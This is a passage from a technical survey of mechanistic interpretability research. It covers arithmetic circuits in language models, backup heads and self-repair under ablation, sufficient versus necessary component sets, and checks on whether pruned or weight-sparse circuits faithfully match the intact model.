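The paper also says that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but this figure is easy to misread. It comes from comparing operators in pairs. On average, the neurons two operators share make up 54% of all the neurons in either set. For two sets of 3,200, this means about 2,240 shared neurons and 960 unshared ones, or 30% of each set. Some of those 960 may also serve a third operator, so the share that is truly unique is probably lower still. (The separation from language tasks looks clearer: *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that the two kinds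 of circuit are broadly separate in Qwen3-8B.)

### Sorting the neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues looked at when the strongest neurons fire and drew up five types of rule:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | An operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same |
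| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. If k prompts satisfy a rule, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and checks whether at least 60% of them satisfy the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplies the neuron's activation by how strongly the neuron's output favors the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator fitted at least one rule.

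The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would match the rule "the first operand is even" on about 50% of prompts. For subtraction results between 150 and 180, the chance rate is only about 9%. Each neuron also had many rules it could match, which makes the 91% figure less impressive.

### How the rules answer "226 − 68 ="

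In the first layer, some MLP neurons respond to properties of single numbers. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads later copy the operands and the operator to the equals sign. There, the layer-24 neuron described at the start raises the scores of results between 150 and 180.

That still leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second neuron raises every number that ends in 8, a third raises every number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and each of the three neurons adds one point. Then 158 gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. The real circuit has many more neurons, with unequal effects.

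Ablation supports this picture. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one rule type to zero, then tested the model on prompts that satisfied the rule and prompts that didn't. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on the other prompts. Many answers stayed correct because other rules also supported them, and because some neurons fail to fire on prompts that satisfy their rule.

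In a second test, the researchers identified the rules a prompt satisfied and ablated the neurons that fitted those rules best. This did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating the 25 best-fitting neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

The number of matching rules doesn't explain the model's mistakes, however. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker.

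### What the figure of 3,200 means

The figure is a count of neurons, and several neurons can follow the same rule or compute parts of one larger calculation. So the count is not enough to conclude that each operation depends on thousands of narrow rules, though that is the simplest reading.

The figure also leaves out the MLPs of the first 16 layers, which the test kept running and which contain about 229,000 neurons. A further test showed that 1% of the neurons in the first layer are enough, but it kept all the neurons in the other 15 layers.

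Even the 3,200 neurons, at 12,288 weights each, contain about 39 million weights, while the complete addition table for numbers from 0 to 300 has only 90,601 entries. The explanation is shorter than the table only if a few general statements describe what the neurons do. This is one reason to measure explanations in bits as well as in components.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer such a statement for addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a approximately as

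helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the number's size and two for its position on each of four circles. C is a matrix, the same for every number, that turns these entries into a full residual stream vector. The size entry adds a straight-line part, which stretches the circles into a helix.

To check that the model uses this structure, they patched the vector for one operand into a prompt with a different operand. In GPT-J, the full vector raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The helix version raised it by 7.21, and a standard nine-dimensional summary of the same vectors raised it by 6.13.

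The proposed method is to add numbers by adding their angles, as the small modular addition networks do. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both operands' helices to the last token, MLPs 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19–27 turn it into an answer.

Subtraction would mean rotating backward around the circles. For "226 − 68 =", each unit on the circle with period 10 is 36 degrees, so 226 is at 216 degrees and 68 is at 288. The difference is −72 degrees, or 288 degrees, which gives a last digit of 8. The circle with period 100 gives 58 as the last two digits, and the straight-line part distinguishes 158 from 58 and 258. This is only an illustration, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested smaller numbers and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

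### One formula for thousands of neurons

Rotation doesn't reduce the number of neurons much. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. The model then completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

What changes is the description. They fitted the input to each neuron with one formula:

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ t + Σ_T c_Tt cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T) ]

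Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T takes the same four periods as before. The form is the same for every neuron, but each neuron has its own values of c and d, 27 numbers in all. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

Many of the narrow rules fit this formula. A neuron for even results follows a wave with period 2, and a neuron for results ending in 8 follows a wave with period 10. Researchers could therefore examine the same neurons and report either thousands of heuristics or one method spread over thousands of neurons.

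The two accounts don't match everywhere. A wave with period 100 that peaks near 165 also peaks near 65 and 265, so it can't by itself explain the neuron for results between 150 and 180. The four periods also don't explain why there would be neurons for remainders after division by 7, 11 or 13. Nikankin and colleagues kept those three divisors in their list and dropped others because no neuron matched them, which implies that some neurons matched the three they kept.

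### What each account leaves open

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on arithmetic in language models as divided into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. If the model uses many separate rules, removing one should mainly hurt the prompts it covers, which is what happened in the ablation tests. But a neuron can respond to a result between 150 and 180 only if something has already done at least a rough subtraction, and the rules don't explain that step.

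Rotation could explain this, and the explanation fits GPT-J's mistakes. Over 70% of the model's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, as one would expect if the last digit is reliable and the tens digit less so. A list of rules could produce the same pattern if the range rules are weaker than the last-digit rules, so this evidence isn't decisive.

The rotation account also has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The helix fit the sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama also uses other methods. For whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard nine-dimensional summary. Still, the representation itself seems to be common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like number representations across model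 families and sizes, and linked their precision to accuracy on several arithmetic tasks.

### Later counts

Later studies of Llama models found both higher and lower counts. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped the neurons of Llama 3 8B by digit position. A neuron belonged to the units group if its activation was similar across problems with the same pair of units digits, such as 7 and 1, and different for other pairs. On average, such a group included 60.3% of the neurons in a layer, or about 8,600.

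The groups affect the answer. Replacing the units group's activity in "347 + 231 =" with its activity in "261 + 512 =" should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer on 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. But a neuron can vary with a digit without contributing much to the answer, so 60.3% is more the share of neurons that carry digit information than the share the model needs.

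Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, got a result much closer to the original figure. They looked for neurons that matter in all three forms of a problem, whether it is written in symbols, Python code or words. In Llama 3 8B, about 100–500 of these shared neurons per layer gave nearly full faithfulness for addition and subtraction, with attention and the first 16 layers left intact. Performance dropped rapidly when the shared neurons were ablated.

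The rules varied more across formats than the neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped. The rules a researcher assigns to a neuron therefore depend partly on the prompts used to label it.

The smallest count comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B on additions of numbers from 1 to 100 and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activity from a month question into an addition prompt, the model often answered with the sum from the month question, such as 14.

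They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, whose outputs point strongly toward the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Setting them to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Zeroing the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group adds a vector on the same circle, and the sum of these vectors points to the remainder when the correct answer is divided by the group's period. The period-2 group has two neurons, which would look like separate rules for odd and even results under a bag-of-heuristics account. Zeroing both shifted probability toward neighboring answers of the wrong parity. Nearly all the neurons that matter for problems about months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

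| Study | How a neuron qualifies | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Patching it changes the answer's probability | 200 per layer in 16 layers |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Its activation distinguishes pairs of digits | About 8,600 per layer |
| Naganna and colleagues | Patching it matters in all three formats | About 100–500 per layer |
| Feucht and colleagues | Its output points toward where the model holds the sum | 28 in one layer |

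Feucht and colleagues reduced only one layer and left the rest of the model whole, which is a much easier test than reducing 16 layers at once, so their count of 28 doesn't mean that the earlier 200 per layer was seven times too high. They also chose the cutoff for including a neuron by eye. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff missed some neurons with long periods.

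Their result makes it harder to read the neurons as independent rules, at least for addition. To compare the two accounts directly, a researcher could replace the activations of the original 3,200 neurons with the values each account predicts and see which account preserves more of the model's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested rotation this way in GPT-J, whereas Nikankin and colleagues tested their rules by removing neurons.

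## Finding the backups: sufficient sets and necessary sets

Some of the arithmetic studies kept a set of neurons and ablated the rest, which tests whether the set is sufficient. Others ablated a set and left the rest running, which tests how much the model depends on it. A set can be sufficient even if the model depends on it little, and the reverse can also happen, so the two tests can give very different neuron counts.

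### Two components that do the same job

Suppose components A and B can each produce a behavior alone. The score is 1 if at least one of them is running and 0 if neither is. Keeping only A gives a faithfulness of 1. Ablating only A changes nothing, because B still produces the behavior, so A's necessity is 0. The same is true of B, and a researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

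The scores reverse if A has to pass a result to B. Keeping only one of them then gives a faithfulness of 0, and ablating either one destroys the behavior.

A larger example combines the two designs. It has three parallel chains of four components each, and any complete chain can do the whole job.

| Design | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest set whose removal kills the behavior | All components used |
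|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, then B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Three chains of four | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Eliminating the behavior in the last row requires removing one component from each chain. So 3, 4 and 12 are all fair answers to how many components that behavior needs. In these examples, any set whose removal eliminates the behavior is a blocking set in Hadad and colleagues' sense, meaning it contains at least one component from every sufficient set.

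### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the indirect object circuit. To check that they hadn't missed any copies of the name movers, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search with the name movers ablated and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They added the eight with the strongest direct influence to the circuit as backup name movers.

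In the intact model, four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy the subject's name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

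They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, excluding its influence on other layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer add more to this logit, and some late MLPs that normally lower it lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

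The mix of responses changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs whose opposing effect shrank, so it doesn't show that a second set of heads can do what layer 23 does.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study of self-repair from whole layers and narrow tasks to single heads on general text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

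Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind self-repair.

Part of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. By a rough estimate, this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, measured on the tokens where that effect is largest. The kind of ablation also affects how often the factor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of such tokens under resampling and on all of them under zero ablation.

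The other mechanism is anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the single most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

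Both mechanisms make a component look less necessary than its direct effect suggests, even when the model has no other way to produce the answer. They therefore add no backups to the component count.

Rushing and Nanda also proposed a reason why true backups might exist. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, heads in several layers can do the same task. The first head to detect that the task is pending does it and marks it as finished, so ablating that head leaves the task for a later one. They support this by pointing out that the backup name movers move names on other text. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate for ablated previous-token and induction heads, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

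### Are backups dormant?

Work from 2026 casts doubt on the picture of components that stay idle until others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers then varied the core's signal gradually instead of just removing it. They found that a downstream component's contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

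E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it has its value for the opposite verdict, and 0 halfway between. "Own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.8 contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0.5 when the core's signal is gone. In an ablation study, this would look like a backup switching on, although the component follows the same rule throughout.

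Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, making them counterweights to the core. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could be applied to also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The count of 52 may overstate how common counterweights are, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The evidence for the straight line comes mostly from one task. If the account holds more widely, many "backups" belong in a description of the intact model, where they work against the answer.

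Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured each head in GPT-2 small in both directions. Let Y be the logit difference. A head's necessity is the drop in Y when its output on the original prompt is replaced by its output on a counterfactual with three unrelated names. Its sufficiency is the rise in Y when its original output goes into the counterfactual run. The gap between them is the interaction:

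interaction = necessity − sufficiency

In the toy case where A or B is enough, each component's interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. In the case where A feeds B, restoring B's saved output would bring the behavior back, as with the "Prize" neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. This kind of sufficiency is therefore easier to meet than faithfulness, which requires B to work from ablated inputs.

One name mover had the highest sufficiency of all 144 heads, 2.575, but ranked only twelfth by necessity, at 0.294. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were in the top 26 by necessity, but only one of them was by sufficiency. Their signal about a repeated name is of little use in a prompt where later heads have neither of the original names to copy.

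The same measurements only partly support the list of backups. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same necessity whether or not the name movers were ablated. Among the other backups, one head's necessity rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated, and another's rose from −0.36 to 0.24, so it switched from hurting the task to helping it.

### Searching after the first ablation

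*Conditional Co-Ablation* automates the search that Wang and colleagues did by hand. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method ablates every other head u twice, once with S running and once with S ablated, and computes

score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S

The effect is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution, so you can measure it without knowing the right answer. A head scores 0 if it is equally important in both conditions, and high if it matters only when S is missing.

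Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backups' direct contribution grew from 0.57 to 1.68. The score separated those backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.94 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based only on the intact model. Accuracy was about 0.40 when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were ablated instead, so the result depends on which heads are removed. It rose to 0.98 with the normalization factors held fixed, which rules out normalization as the source of the signal. These accuracies treat all eight heads as true backups for the name movers, and some may not be.

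Finding likely backups is not enough, because the enlarged circuit should also be complete. The paper measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the logit difference drops in the full model and how much it drops in the circuit when the name movers are ablated.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
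| Primary circuit plus the method's top eight heads | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads with the largest effects after ablation | 0.18 |

The top eight heads close about half of the gap. A simpler ranking, which ignores how important the heads were beforehand, closes more of it but seems to pick heads that are important for other reasons. The researchers ablated the name movers and froze each group of eight at its normal output so that it couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90 when the method's heads were frozen, and by only 0.03 when the simpler ranking's were.

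The results beyond this circuit are weaker. In eight other models, adding heads chosen by the method improved circuits for copying repeated text more than adding random heads did. The chosen heads outperformed each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method also requires the researcher to supply the primary set, and ablating the backups as well could expose another group of heads.

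### Holding the backups fixed

*Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, starts from a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But it does make a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

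The equivalent in a model is to ablate a component while pinning possible backups, called witnesses, at the values they had on the original prompt. Without witnesses, the backups in the indirect object circuit scored higher than the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. Adding witnesses reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

Pinning works only when the backup changes its activity in response to the ablation. In the toy case, if A and B are both fully active in the intact model, B still produces the behavior when pinned at its normal value, so ablating A still changes nothing. Only ablating both reveals that they matter. The researchers therefore average over many sets of ablated components as well as many sets of witnesses, and call the result a witness-integrated set effect.

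Testing every set is impossible, so the search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try. It gives each head a score, draws sets that favor high-scoring heads, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose ablation does the most damage. The sets start large, so that a component and its backup are likely to appear together, and then shrink to separate the useful heads from the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shrink from 142 heads to 7.

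### Kill and net

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their measure of necessity "kill":

kill(C) = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M without C) is the score when only the circuit is ablated, and the other terms are the same as in the faithfulness formula. In these experiments, ∅ means every attention head is ablated while the MLPs keep running. A kill of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the heads.

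Kill and faithfulness can differ widely, as they do for the 26-head indirect object circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, ablating only the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. That gives a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61 and a kill of 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29. Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating everything because the other heads, which help when the circuit is intact, favor the wrong name when it is ablated.

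A high kill score can also come from breaking something that many behaviors share. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first MLP alone destroys every task that the researchers tested. The smallest set that kills the indirect object behavior could therefore have just one member, which would say almost nothing about how the model picks a name. "Net" corrects for this by subtracting the damage to other tasks:

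net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.75 on its own task and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 on four others. The negative value counts as 0, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.1 and the net is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65.

The main experiments covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are averages over the 15 combinations, summarized with the circuit recognition score, which favors small circuits:

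| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner barely beats patching heads one at a time. Its averages rise to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54 when the researchers pick the best setting for each task and each measure, which favors it. Its clearer practical advantage is speed on the largest model, where training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching heads separately.

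Witnesses also helped less than the indirect object example suggests. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores. Training on large sets first helped more, improving all three scores in all three models.

The comparison with Matryoshka attribution shows how much the training test matters. That method learns by keeping a circuit and ablating the rest, while JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit. Matryoshka attribution had higher faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, but JuntaLearner had higher kill in 12 and higher net in 13. In Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three because it kept choosing heads that several tasks share.

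### Which count to use

A small sufficient set is enough to predict the intact model's output on similar prompts. It can leave out any backup that has little effect while the model is intact. The 13-head version of the indirect object circuit is reasonable for this purpose, as long as it is also faithful on individual prompts.

Editing a behavior requires a set of components whose removal changes it. Ablating the three name movers, which write the answer, would be a poor way to stop GPT-2 small from picking the right name, because 89% of the logit difference would remain (2.29 of 2.57). The relevant count is the size of the smallest set with a high kill, and also a high net if other abilities should survive.

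Ruling out a hidden route is harder. If the behavior survives the removal of a known circuit, another route must be able to produce at least part of it. If the behavior disappears, the removal may have broken an input that a second route also needed, as ablating the first MLP would. A researcher would have to remove only the parts specific to the known route, search for anything that still supports the behavior, add it to the list and repeat. The goal is to list all the components used, which is the last column of the toy table. The list can be incomplete even when a round finds nothing new, because the search may have missed a route or a route may be active only on other prompts.

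## Checking that a small circuit is the one the model uses

A search for a small circuit can find one that produces the right answer through a computation the intact model never uses. Even a small model has a vast number of possible circuits, and keeping only one of them damages the model differently depending on which one is kept. A search that rewards right answers can select a circuit for which this damage happens to produce those answers.

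*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that pruning with zero or mean ablation might learn a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. It compares this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that can do a given task.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a circuit is the one the model uses. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with perfect scores in the same small network, and a single circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in several valid ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms against the internal states of a network trained to compute "exclusive or", and both matched perfectly, each in several places.

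### Transformers with most weights set to zero

One response is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

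They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. A node was a neuron, a coordinate inside an attention head, or a coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right completion. They fixed the remaining nodes at their average values over the training data.

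The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The main measure of size was the number of edges, and a dense model has an edge between almost every pair of nodes that could have one. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from fewer edges per node rather than fewer nodes.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared circuits in an image model, DeiT-B, with circuits in versions of the model whose weights were pruned after training. The pruned models' circuits contained 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights but more nodes on average.

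The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching completion. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 edges to the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues also ablated only the circuits' nodes, which severely damaged performance on the tasks.

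Better evidence comes from a circuit that predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model, which an accidental circuit would be unlikely to do. The circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the unpruned model often failed to close long nested lists properly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable to the dilution too.

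Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

In early 2026, jacob_drori, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship program, replicated the work on a smaller scale and posted the results on the forum LessWrong as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, all three sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

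The first task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". Pruning found circuits of around 10 nodes for this. The post then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "when" for sentences about a woman and "is" for sentences about a man. Pruning found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the pruning itself must have created most of the solution. The real task took fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring.

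The circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the intact model, one head attends strongly to the name when the model chooses the pronoun. The pruned circuit had lost the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head gave every earlier token equal weight. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active mainly on names, so an average over the sentence still carried the name's gender.

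Some nodes played different roles in the pruned and intact models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the intact one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The third problem appeared on new prompts. The task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. All the prompts used for pruning had one man and one woman, so two rules would work:

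| Rule | One man and one woman | Two people of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first person's gender | Right | Right |
| Choose the opposite of the second person's gender | Right | Wrong |

The intact model was right on 89% of mixed prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits had captured only the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

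The smallest circuits also depended on zero ablation. With mean ablation, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes, though a commenter on the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Normalization also helped keep the count low, because the rescaling that produces some self-repair lets a few nodes have the effect that many nodes had together in the intact model. Freezing the normalization factors at their original values made the circuits much larger at the same loss. Freezing them improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete fix.

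These results cast more doubt on the pruning method than on the weight-sparse models, as jacob_drori acknowledges. The OpenAI models were larger, their circuits came from mean ablation, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted the unpruned model's mistakes. The 16-fold figure is less certain because it depends on pruning both the sparse and the dense models. Checking it would require repeating the comparison with a method that finds more faithful circuits.

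### When the faithfulness score favors the worse circuit

Ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain, so a circuit can score highly because it performs well on those altered inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change in inputs "context distortion".

One study compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It measured each circuit's KL divergence from the model on one set of prompts, then tested how well the circuit reproduced the model's behavior on other prompts, usually as the share of its answers that matched the model's. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the second test in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

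Some disagreement is normal, because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution and the second test covers only the answer. But the gaps could be large. In a separate experiment, the researchers made random edits to the known circuit for the later-year task and compared pairs of edited circuits. The KL score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zero ablation. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the worse circuit did about 26 percentage points worse on average.

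Geng and colleagues then restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent cases, and the ranking reversed in 96. This supports their explanation, although they had selected both the cases and the signals. Their second test is also an imperfect reference, because it too runs the circuit with everything else resampled.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A common check is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Khadka made this comparison and also checked whether ablating the circuit destroys the behavior and whether the circuit contains the components found in earlier manual work.

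Beating random circuits is easy, though. If a behavior needs 20 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with 90% probability contains all 20 only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. If it keeps each edge with 10% probability, the chance is 10⁻²⁰. The 30-node circuit for the nonsense task would almost certainly also beat random circuits of its size. A better control is to run the same search on a task the model never learned, or on a model with random weights, and see how small a circuit it finds.

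Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed stricter statistical tests. An ideal circuit should have three properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the intact model on about half the prompts and scores lower on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt has no statistical relationship to the intact model's score.
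- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including two in transformers compiled from programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
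| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. They still outperformed most random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit and 20% of those in the indirect object circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

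Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test detected no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real departure. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the errors, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in an average faithfulness score.

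### When two searches disagree

If two searches return different circuits, one circuit may be wrong, or each may capture part of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in their copying circuits. Edges that appeared only in circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

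The tests can detect real differences between circuits. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for each rule. Using the same search and comparison, they found that the circuits differed in both function and structure.

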